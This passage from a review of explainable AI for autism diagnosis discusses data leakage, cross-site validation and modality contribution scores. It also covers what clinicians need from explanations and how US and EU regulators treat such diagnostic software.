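Vidya and colleagues describe the selection of features before the stage at which they divide the participants into five folds. If the selection used everyone's labels, it could have inflated the result considerably. Imagine 884 people, half of them labelled autistic at random, and 6,670 independent columns of random numbers. In the 1,000 columns that differ most between the groups, the average difference δ is about 0.127 standard deviations, purely by chance. The test participants helped to create these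 differences, so the differences also hold for them. A classifier that simply adds up the *k* selected columns, with the signs they have in the training data, would then have an accuracy of about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{k}}{2}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.127\sqrt{1000}}{2}\right) \approx 98\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With selection inside the training folds, the same classifier would score 50%. Real correlations between brain regions overlap, which makes the effect smaller. With a tenth as many independent columns, the formula gives about 74%. The calculation does not establish that leakage occurred in the Plymouth study, but an accuracy of 98% is convincing only if the researchers repeated the selection within each fold.

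Studies that separate test data more strictly from model development get lower results, but still well above chance. *Coevolutionary balance of resting-state brain networks in autism* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.79 on a test set of adult men from ABIDE that was not used in any decision about features or settings.

### Results on unseen sites

Rahman and colleagues provide the best evidence here that brain scans carry usable information about the diagnosis. Within each fold, they selected features and built the population graph using only the training participants. They also ran a leave-one-site-out test, training the model on 16 sites and testing it on the remaining one, so the model could not improve its accuracy by learning the test site's scanner characteristics or proportion of autistic participants.

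The model combines functional connectivity with structural connectivity, which describes similarities in anatomy between regions. In ten-fold cross-validation, functional connectivity alone reached 77.4% and structural connectivity alone 73.3%. Linking similar patients by age, sex and site raised these figures to 82.6% and 81.0%, and the full model reached 84.4%. It averaged 82.0% across unseen sites, or about 83% if each person counts equally. The small drop suggests that most of what the model learned was not specific to one site.

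The model uses cross-attention to combine the two kinds of scan, but it is designed to preserve "the dominant role of functional connectivity". The functional data supply the queries, and the network adds them back after the attention step. A high attention-derived score for fMRI would partly reflect this design choice. The single-modality results are better evidence, and in them functional connectivity is only slightly ahead once the patient graph is included.

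Accuracy at individual sites also differed widely from the average. It was 95.5% at Trinity College Dublin and 63.6% at Kennedy Krieger, where a model that labelled everyone a control might have done about as well. Small samples explain part of the spread, since Kennedy Krieger had only 33 participants. But accuracy also differed between the two largest sites. It was 91.9% at New York University and 78.3% at the University of Michigan, a gap of about three standard errors.

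Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 80.0% to 81.1% across unseen sites, depending on the brain atlas. This is slightly higher than their 78.6% to 79.3% in ordinary cross-validation, which is surprising because unseen sites are the harder test. The two tests probably used different samples, because the 87.5% reported for Carnegie Mellon is impossible with the 11 people from that site in the 871-person sample. Their accuracy at Trinity was about 76% to 78%, far below Rahman's, so a site that is easy for one model is not necessarily easy for another.

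Models can reach similar accuracy at two sites while using different brain regions. In *A novel approach for ASD recognition based on graph attention networks*, the regions the model marked as important differed between sites, with some overlap. A single score for "fMRI" would not show this difference.

### A community sample

ABIDE compares people recruited as autistic with controls recruited as typically developing. Zeevi, Acosta-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Multimodal Neuroimaging and Physical-Health Markers for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, instead used the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which recruited almost 12,000 American children aged nine and ten from the general population. After exclusions, they had 118 children whose parents reported an autism diagnosis and 8,385 others. They matched the groups on age, sex and ethnicity within each fold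 and selected features from the training data only.

| Data | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Brain imaging | 0.59 | 0.53–0.64 |
| Physical health, including sleep | 0.66 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.62–0.73 |

Imaging alone did better than guessing, but adding it to the health data raised the AUC by only 0.02, well within the uncertainty. The modality-level Shapley value, calculated using AUC, is 0.055 for imaging and 0.125 for health data. Imaging would look more important in a ranking of individual features, because five of the top ten in the combined model were imaging features.

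The low AUC does not prove that the results on ABIDE are wrong. Parents' reports are less reliable than clinical assessments, the study had only 118 cases, and the researchers chose a simple model and had no second dataset to validate it on. Still, the sample resembles the general population much more closely than ABIDE does.

The proportion of autistic people in a population also affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. In the final ABCD sample, 1.4% of participants were autistic. If MMGL kept its published sensitivity of 90.3% and specificity of 89.3% in such a population, only about 11% of the people it classified as autistic would be autistic. For the other 89%, a faithful score would accurately describe how the model used each modality, but the diagnosis would be wrong. A larger share of positive results would be correct in a specialist clinic, where more of the patients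 are autistic.

### What validation on new sites would add

A score can be faithful to a network even if that network fails on data from outside ABIDE. If MMGL relied on a connectivity pattern that accompanies autism only in ABIDE, its connectivity score could be just as high at a new hospital while its accuracy fell to chance. Testing the unchanged model at hospitals that played no part in its development would reveal this failure. Leave-one-site-out results are only a partial substitute, because researchers have designed and compared models on the same 17 ABIDE sites for years.

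A test at a new site should measure both accuracy and the effect of replacing the connectivity data. If neither drops much from its level on ABIDE, the model probably relies on something in the scans that is not specific to ABIDE. If accuracy stays the same but the effect of replacing connectivity shrinks, the model is relying more on another input at the new site, and the scores from ABIDE don't describe its behaviour there.

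Testing at new sites cannot rule out a confounder present at every site. If autistic children move more than other children in every scanner, a model that detects movement will pass at every hospital. The validation also needs groups that moved equally, or a test such as Spisak's within each diagnosis. It should include patients whom doctors assessed for autism but diagnosed with something else, such as ADHD, because a clinic rarely needs help to tell autistic patients from people with no difficulties.

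## What clinicians need from an explanation

A model that passed these tests at new hospitals would still have to be useful to a doctor. Suppose its report on a child gives an 82% probability of autism and adds "fMRI 62%, demographics 13%", similar to the scores in the earlier worked example. How useful the fMRI and demographics scores are depends on what the doctor can do with them.

### Four uses for one chart

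The doctor might use the chart to decide whether to trust the diagnosis. The scores can help with this only if they differ between correct and incorrect diagnoses. Suppose the model classifies 100 children as autistic and is correct about 80 of them. If connectivity gets a high score in 72 of those 80 children and in 18 of the other 20, a high score leaves the chance of a correct diagnosis at 80% (72 of 90). If it gets a high score in only eight of the 20, a high score raises the chance to 90% (72 of 80). Even a faithful score can be useless for this decision, because the model may rely on connectivity just as much in the children it misclassifies.

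If the child moved in the scanner, the doctor has to decide whether to repeat the scan. A high connectivity score, if faithful, gives some reason to repeat it, because the result then depends on data that movement has distorted. But the doctor needs to know how much the model's probability would change with a cleaner scan of the same child. Replacing the child's data with another person's doesn't measure that change. A developer could estimate it from children scanned twice, once with a lot of movement and once with little.

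The scores are even less help in deciding whether to order a missing test. They divide 100% of the contribution among the inputs the model already has, but the doctor needs a forecast of how much a new result could change the diagnosis. Kamalov could check such forecasts for dementia only because he already had the test results and had hidden them from the model.

Finally, the doctor may have to explain the result to the family. Parents could easily take "fMRI 62%" to mean that the diagnosis is 62% certain, or that the scan shows most of what makes their child autistic, when at best the number describes how a program used its data.

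### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed six intensive-care clinicians and four emergency clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. They then asked what the clinicians would want to know about the system.

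The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They repeatedly asked which variables had driven a prediction, especially one that contradicted their judgment, and they wanted this for individual patients as well as for patients in general. A modality score is much less specific than what they asked for. A doctor told that falling blood pressure set off an alarm can check the blood pressure, but one told that connectivity drove an autism diagnosis has 6,105 correlations to consider and no accepted way to interpret them.

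Clinicians also wanted to know how certain the model was and when it lacked relevant information, such as part of a patient's history. Modality scores provide neither piece of information. Some clinicians suggested that the model should report a result only when it was very certain. The clinicians thought that seeing similar patients could help with a diagnosis, though not in an emergency. MMGL uses similar patients through its population graph but doesn't show them in its chart.

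Tonekaboni and colleagues used the interviews to derive three criteria for judging explanations. One is that the form of the explanation should suit the clinical task. Another is actionability, meaning that the explanation should inform what the clinician does next. They note that highlighting age is pointless if the follow-up is the same at every age. A contribution score such as "demographics 13%" has the same weakness.

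Their remaining criterion, consistency, requires an explanation to change when the prediction changes, but not merely because of the model's design. MMGL can fail the first requirement because a different random choice of neighbours can alter a patient's probability while the scores stay the same. MM-GTUNets can fail the second because different gate settings can give identical predictions but very different scores. Explanations that don't use attention can also be inconsistent. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) tested two widely used explanation methods on three models and found only moderate agreement between pairs of methods.

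The interviews covered only acute care, and most participants knew clinical machine learning well. An autism assessment allows much more time, so clinicians doing one might want more detail.

### The Clinical XAI Guidelines

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, extended their earlier work on brain tumours. They showed a prototype to 30 neurosurgeons and drew up five criteria for clinical explanations, based partly on the surgeons' comments. The right-hand column of the table applies these criteria to modality scores like MMGL's.

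| Criterion | Requirement | Modality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Users need no technical knowledge | Easy to read, but easy to misread as certainty or cause |
| Clinical relevance | The explanation supports the doctor's reasoning | Names a kind of data, not a finding |
| Truthfulness | The explanation reflects how the model decided | No published test patient by patient |
| Informative plausibility | Reasonable-looking explanations go with correct predictions | No published test |
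| Computational efficiency | The explanation arrives within an acceptable time | Immediate, because the model has already computed the weights |

The neurosurgeons expected an explanation to show which imaging modalities mattered most to the model, and they accepted that its ranking might differ from their own. They also wanted to see the relevant features within each image. Heatmaps puzzled them because a heatmap marks a location but doesn't describe what is abnormal there. A modality score provides neither the location nor a description of the abnormality.

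The guidelines repeat the earlier advice to test truthfulness before plausibility, and warn that an untruthful explanation can lead doctors to reject correct advice.

Jin and colleagues also tested heatmap methods on a second task, recognising a torn meniscus from three MRI views of the knee. As before, they compared each heatmap's ranking of the modalities with a ranking by Shapley values. Average rank correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 for brain tumours, but from −0.52 to 0.35 for knees. A method's success on one task did not predict its success on the other, so a developer cannot assume that a modality score validated on one model will be truthful for another.

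To test informative plausibility, the researchers compared how well the heatmaps matched clinical knowledge for correct and incorrect predictions. No method showed a significant difference on knees. On tumours, occlusion showed the clearest difference, with a median match of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for incorrect ones, but the two ranges overlapped too much for a doctor to rely on the heatmap's appearance to catch an error.

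Attention weights clearly do well on only one criterion, speed. The slowest heatmap method, which samples Shapley values for parts of the image, took more than half an hour per patient on both tasks. But with only four modalities, measured effects are also quick to compute, so speed is a weak reason to prefer attention scores.

### Experiments on clinicians' decisions

An explanation that clinicians want may not improve their diagnoses. In a randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues used a deliberately biased model to test whether explanations help. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the study, which included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant received written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia,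 heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

Participants first diagnosed two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. About half of the participants also saw image explanations.

| Model's advice | Change in accuracy from baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
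| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even the top of that range is less than the 11.3 points lost. The explanations exposed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not protect the clinicians. A modality chart would have hidden the problem, because it would have shown a large contribution from the chest X-ray, as a doctor would expect.

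*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which explanations added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy. The 35 surgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% once the heatmap was added. Only the prediction produced a significant improvement. The surgeons saw the heatmap last, so some of the final 0.8-point gain could come from looking at the scan again.

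Research from 2026 suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on who reads it. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, on diagnosing skin disease. Some of them saw explanations written by a language model. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, while non-experts trusted the explanations whether they were right or wrong. Solan (2026), in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading explanations made junior medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

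The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three received a language model's output as a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while the list led doctors to follow more wrong suggestions, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. The list was the format closest to ordinary clinical practice, so a familiar format isn't necessarily safe. With 23 to 30 physicians per group, the ranking of formats could easily change in a larger study.

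In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays under four conditions, three with different types of explanation and one with none. The language-based explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heatmaps 2.73 for understandability, below both a box around the finding (3.67) and no explanation at all (3.24).

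Some experiments do find a benefit from explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made participants more accurate, but the AI's advice was correct in every case. When the advice is always correct, anything that persuades people to follow it improves their accuracy. A study has to include wrong advice to show whether an explanation helps people recognise it.

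### The missing experiment on modality scores

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment measuring how attention-derived modality scores affect clinicians' diagnoses. Explanations of any kind are rarely studied with doctors. Of the 102 papers on explainable medical imaging that Jin and colleagues reviewed for their earlier study, 8% had doctors judge the explanations and 5% combined such judgments with computational tests.

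In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts diagnosed five people from their recorded data, then judged an Alzheimer's disease model's prediction for each person and the explanation given for it. They accepted both in 71% of responses. In another 14%, they agreed with the prediction but not the explanation. All five predictions were correct, so the study could not show whether the explanations would have helped the experts notice a mistake.

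*Holistic Artificial Intelligence in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (2025) presents a multimodal model that writes a short explanation of the findings behind each prediction. Human annotators rated 50 explanations per task, and a language model, checked against their ratings, then scored 1,000. High ratings show that readers found the explanations good, but the study did not measure whether doctors who read them made better decisions.

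*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* offers a better design. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features and showed doctors the false explanations without telling them. The same could be done with modality scores. Doctors would diagnose patients using the model's prediction alone, with the patient's own score chart, or with another patient's, and the cases would include wrong predictions. If doctors did equally well with either chart, the patient's own scores would not have helped. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 75% to 80% would require roughly 1,100 independent diagnoses per group, and more if each doctor diagnosed many patients.

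### Trust without accuracy

A convincing chart can make doctors follow a model more often without making them right more often. Suppose that a doctor and a model disagree about 20 children. The model is right about ten of them and the doctor about the other ten. Without a chart, the doctor switches to the model's diagnosis in eight cases, and the model is right in four of them. With the chart, the doctor switches in 16 cases, and the model is right in eight. The final diagnosis is correct for ten of the 20 children either way.

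Deferring to the model more often would help doctors if the model were right in most disagreements. But then stating the model's accuracy might help as much as the chart, without suggesting that doctors had checked the model's reasoning.

MMGL's charts could easily have this effect. Connectivity scored high on average in the autistic group, and a doctor who has read about brain differences in autism will find that reasonable. If the chart looks much the same when the model wrongly classifies a child as autistic, the doctor will find it reasonable then too. A chart that attributes a diagnosis to "fMRI" is also very generic, and this may add to its appeal. MIT reports that non-experts in the skin study found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

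In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues warn that explanations added to a black box afterwards leave users believing they understand it better than they do. They call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Attention weights may strengthen this impression because they are part of the model's computation.

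### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that doctors should rely on evidence that a model works, not on explanations of individual results. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to create justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias for individual patients, but are more useful for examining a model's behaviour across many patients.

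Supporters of validation also point out that medicine often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Some convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a theory predicted that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted the theory. On this view, an accurate model that nobody can explain serves patients better than a less accurate one with a clear rationale.

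Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this is a false choice, because developers should validate every model whether or not they explain it. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may differ from the patients a clinic sees later. An explanation might show that a model is clinically implausible before a trial begins, or help users spot a failure that the trial missed. They also argue that a model is better compared to a radiography machine than to a drug, because hospitals expect the machine's operators to understand it well enough to control its failures.

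Cinà and colleagues make their best case for explaining individual results when the inputs have a clear meaning. If a model bases its prediction on a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense. They accept that images are harder, because a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney cannot know whether the model recognised a kidney. A score for connectivity has the same problem, but a doctor could at least recognise a high score for scan quality as a warning.

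*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be valuable even if it only approximates the model's reasoning, because it can give users a functional understanding of the system, improve the accuracy of clinicians working with AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. For modality scores, functional understanding would mean being able to predict how the output responds when a modality changes. Attention scores allow this only if they track measured effects. Experiments so far give mixed support for the accuracy benefit, and a clinician who uses an unfaithful score to justify a decision gives a false reason for it.

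Both sides want validation, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem insofar as it stops models from working in new settings or keeps clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. Experiments are needed to test whether a modality chart helps with either problem, and the results may differ between a developer who reviews thousands of charts and a doctor who sees one.

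### What families receive

Explanations can serve patients' interests as well as doctors' accuracy. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* considers explanations in light of four principles of medical ethics, including respect for patients' autonomy. Patients asked to accept a diagnosis, or to consent to the use of AI in reaching it, have an interest in knowing what it is based on. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Neither work deals specifically with autism.

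Parents and autistic people may also be more easily misled than clinicians. Columbia DBMI reports that in the skin study, written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, but also made them more likely to trust it when it was wrong. A family would usually see the model's result only after a doctor had accepted it, which would probably increase their trust.

When a clinician explains a behavioural assessment by describing how a child responded during the ADOS, the parents can answer that the child was ill that day or behaves differently at home. An autistic adult can say whether the account of their childhood is right. A modality contribution score such as "fMRI 62%" gives them nothing to recognise or correct, so a clinician who wants to explain the diagnosis will have to return to what people observed.

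## What regulators ask for

A company that sells a diagnostic model has to decide whether to display a modality score and what to call it. Neither US nor EU law requires the model to report how much each kind of data contributed. But if the company displays the score as an explanation, it is making a claim about the product, and regulators can ask for evidence.

### Software that reads brain scans in the United States

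The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
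2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not binding. The agency replaced its 2022 interpretation on 6 January 2026. Critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The current text, dated 29 January, makes only a minor correction to the 6 January version.

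MMGL fails the first criterion because it analyses fMRI scans. It would probably still fail if other software calculated the connectivity table and the model received only the finished numbers. The FDA regards a program that reads a finished file of a patient's genetic variants as a device, because the file is still a pattern from the sequencing machine. A table of 6,105 correlations is related to the scanner in much the same way. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so a program that reads only the report can pass the first criterion.

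The same rule covers dementia models that use scans. The FDA gives the example of a program that recommends treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for this program, but would if it also analysed PET images.

No explanation, however good, would therefore exempt MMGL from device regulation. MMGL also does not have to meet the fourth criterion, which is only a condition for the exemption. The FDA can authorise a device whose reasoning no doctor can review.

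### The independent-review test

Independent review matters more for a multimodal model that uses no images or signals, such as one combining a caregiver questionnaire, a clinician's observations and a demographic record. Such a model would first have to meet the third criterion, which the FDA interprets as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis. The agency makes an allowance where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. One example is a program that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It is unclear whether the FDA would treat a probability of autism the same way.

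For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that its maker identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should also give the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs. The agency adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

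One example of failure is closely related to modality scores. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs. The FDA still considers it a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and provides no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

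A chart showing "caregiver questionnaire 62%, clinician's observations 25%, demographics 13%" would address only part of the last objection, because it names kinds of data, whereas the FDA's example concerns variables. A questionnaire may contain dozens of questions, and a doctor needs to know which answers mattered to review the basis of the result. In an example that passes, software for chronic lung disease shows facts a doctor can check: the patient's age and average daily steps beside those of similar patients, and the number of days of missing data.

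The FDA does not specify how a company should determine which variables influenced a recommendation. A company could list the inputs that received the most attention and appear to comply. But if the software relied on other inputs, a doctor who reviewed the list would not have reviewed the basis for the recommendation. The fourth criterion therefore seems to require faithfulness, even though the FDA does not use the word and sets no test for it.

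### What an application to the FDA should contain

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes what a maker should submit before selling software that is a medical device. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version will still consist of recommendations.

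The draft asks makers to describe the inputs, the output and its meaning, the development data, the accuracy with confidence intervals, and the known limitations. It also asks them to explain any other metrics or visualisations that add context to the output, which includes a chart of modality scores.

The FDA warns that explainability tools "could also significantly mislead users" unless makers design and validate them well for those users. It recommends "appropriate testing" of explainability metrics and visualisations, which is the closest thing to a faithfulness test in these US documents. But the draft does not define the testing, so a maker could interpret it as a survey of whether doctors find the chart clear.

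Some of the draft's reasoning also favours plausibility. The agency values explanations partly because they can increase users' confidence in the output, and it reports that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled willingness to use a device.

Other recommendations apply to problems with attention-derived scores. The FDA wants evidence of repeatability, meaning that repeated measurements of the same patient under the same conditions give similar outputs. MMGL's outputs could vary too much because it selects a patient's neighbours at random. The agency also wants results for subgroups, and warns that a model can learn a spurious pattern when patients from different groups come from different hospitals.

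In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that it may not be feasible to explain a complex neural network so that users completely understand its recommendations. It asks makers to evaluate whether users can interpret the output correctly and apply it in real clinical decisions, but does not conclude that such networks are unacceptable.

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly issued similarly flexible principles, which they offer as considerations rather than rules. The MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) defines "logic" as information about how a model reached an output, and "explainability" as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. The regulators consider it good practice to share the logic when it is available and easy to understand. A maker who has no reliable account of the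 logic can follow the principles by reporting performance and limitations instead. An unfaithful score would give users wrong information about the logic.

US law is stricter about false statements. A device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular. The law does not mention modality scores, but a label such as "contribution of each input to this diagnosis" is a factual claim that the device's behaviour can show to be false.

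### Two autism devices on the US market

The FDA has authorised software that helps doctors diagnose autism. It granted marketing authorisation to Canvas Dx, made by Cognoa, in June 2021. A year later it cleared EarliPoint, made by EarliTec Diagnostics. Neither uses brain scans, and doctors are meant to use each alongside their own assessment.

Canvas Dx is multimodal in the ordinary sense. A caregiver answers a questionnaire and uploads home videos, trained analysts rate the child's behaviour in the videos, and a clinician completes another questionnaire. An algorithm combines the answers and ratings. EarliPoint instead records where a child looks while watching short videos of social scenes and compares the pattern with reference data.

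The main evidence for each device came from a study that compared its results with specialists' diagnoses. Megerian and colleagues (2022) published the Canvas Dx trial as *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder*. Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023) reported the EarliPoint study in *Eye-Tracking–Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis of Autism*.

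| | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the analysis | 425 | 475 |
| Age | 18–72 months | 16–30 months |
| Sensitivity | 98.4%, among children with a definite result | 71.0% |
| Specificity | 78.9%, among children with a definite result | 80.7% |
| Indeterminate results | 68.2% | None in the analysis |
| Result for the clinician | Positive, negative or indeterminate | Positive or negative, with indices of social disability, verbal ability and nonverbal ability |

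The accuracy figures for Canvas Dx cover fewer than a third of the children, because the device is designed to give no result when its inputs do not support a confident one. Specialists agreed with 80.8% of its positive results and 98.3% of its negative results. Megerian and colleagues also report that, among all the children, the device correctly identified only 63 of the 122 who were autistic (51.6%) and correctly ruled out autism in only 56 of the other 303 (18.5%).

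In its draft guidance, the FDA illustrates why both sets of figures matter by comparing two hypothetical skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. One app rejects more images as poor quality and may look more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. The agency suggests also calculating the result as if the model had failed on every rejected case. An autism model that refused scans with a lot of head movement would need the same calculation, because the children it excluded might be those with the greatest difficulties.

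EarliPoint gave a result for every child in the analysis and made more errors as a result. The specialists were uncertain of the diagnosis in 140 of the 475 children. Among the other 335, sensitivity was 78.0% and specificity was 85.4%.

Both studies recruited young children like those the devices were meant for, whereas ABIDE contains older participants whom researchers had already classified as autistic or as controls. If 29% of a group were autistic, as in the Canvas Dx trial, about 78% of MMGL's positive results would be correct, based on its published sensitivity and specificity. That is close to the figure for Canvas Dx, but it assumes that MMGL would be equally accurate in children it has never been tested on.

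With the Canvas Dx decision, the FDA also created a legal category for devices that aid the diagnosis of autism in children. Makers of these devices must test clinical performance against a reference diagnosis, document the algorithm, and show that the intended users can operate the device correctly. The labelling must help clinicians interpret every output. Unlike the guidance, these requirements are binding, but they do not require makers to report how much each input contributed. If a maker added modality scores to the report, the labelling would have to help clinicians interpret those too.

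Cognoa could in principle calculate a score for each of the caregiver's answers, the video ratings and the clinician's answers. The trial tested the device's diagnostic results, so it would provide no evidence for such scores. EarliPoint's extra indices are easier to validate because they describe the child, and Jones and colleagues compared them with standard clinical assessments of the same abilities. Researchers can check a modality score only against the model's behaviour, since the model is what it describes.

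### Medical devices under EU law

In the European Union, a diagnostic model has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and will also have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The MDR places software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, has to assess it before sale. Manufacturers need clinical evidence for the software's intended purpose, and the software must perform reliably and repeatably.

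The MDR has no specific rule on explanations of individual results, but Article 7 forbids manufacturers from misleading users by claiming that a device has functions or properties it lacks. If a manufacturer advertises that a chart of contribution scores "shows why the model reached this diagnosis" and the scores do not track the model's behaviour, the claim could arguably break this rule, even if the diagnoses are accurate.

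The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the MDR requires a third party to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. An autism classifier sold to hospitals would almost certainly be high-risk.

Articles 13 and 14 apply to all high-risk systems, including such devices. Under Article 13, makers must design the system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", any capabilities the system has for providing information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualifier, a device that doesn't explain individual results could comply.

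Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limitations, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and decide when to disregard it. An explanation might help with these tasks, but an unfaithful one would make them harder, since a doctor cannot interpret an output correctly from a wrong account of it.

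Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. This covers systems listed in Annex III, which includes uses such as employment and access to public services. It does not cover a classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The right could apply if a public authority used a system built to decide who is eligible for disability support or health services.

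### The postponed dates

The AI Act's requirements for medical devices are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

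Device makers had lobbied for a single set of rules under the MDR. Taylor Wessing reports that the May 2026 political agreement rejected this, although the European Commission may limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the MDR. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes to that agreement in the final text were mainly technical. The Commission has separately proposed revising the MDR so that the AI Act would have only a limited role for medical devices. The present versions of Articles 13 and 14 may therefore never apply to these devices.

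Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the new requirements will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their makers substantially change the design after the relevant date, and that the regulation does not clarify what "substantial" means. A hospital could therefore still be using a model with an untested modality chart well after August 2028.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as high-risk merely because it is part of a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger health. A manufacturer would have a weak case for exempting a chart of attention-derived modality scores on this basis, because the scores come from the diagnostic model itself and a misleading chart could persuade a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis.

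### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides another right to an explanation, which already applies. People can ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her as a poor risk.

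The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. It added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the requirement by telling people the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

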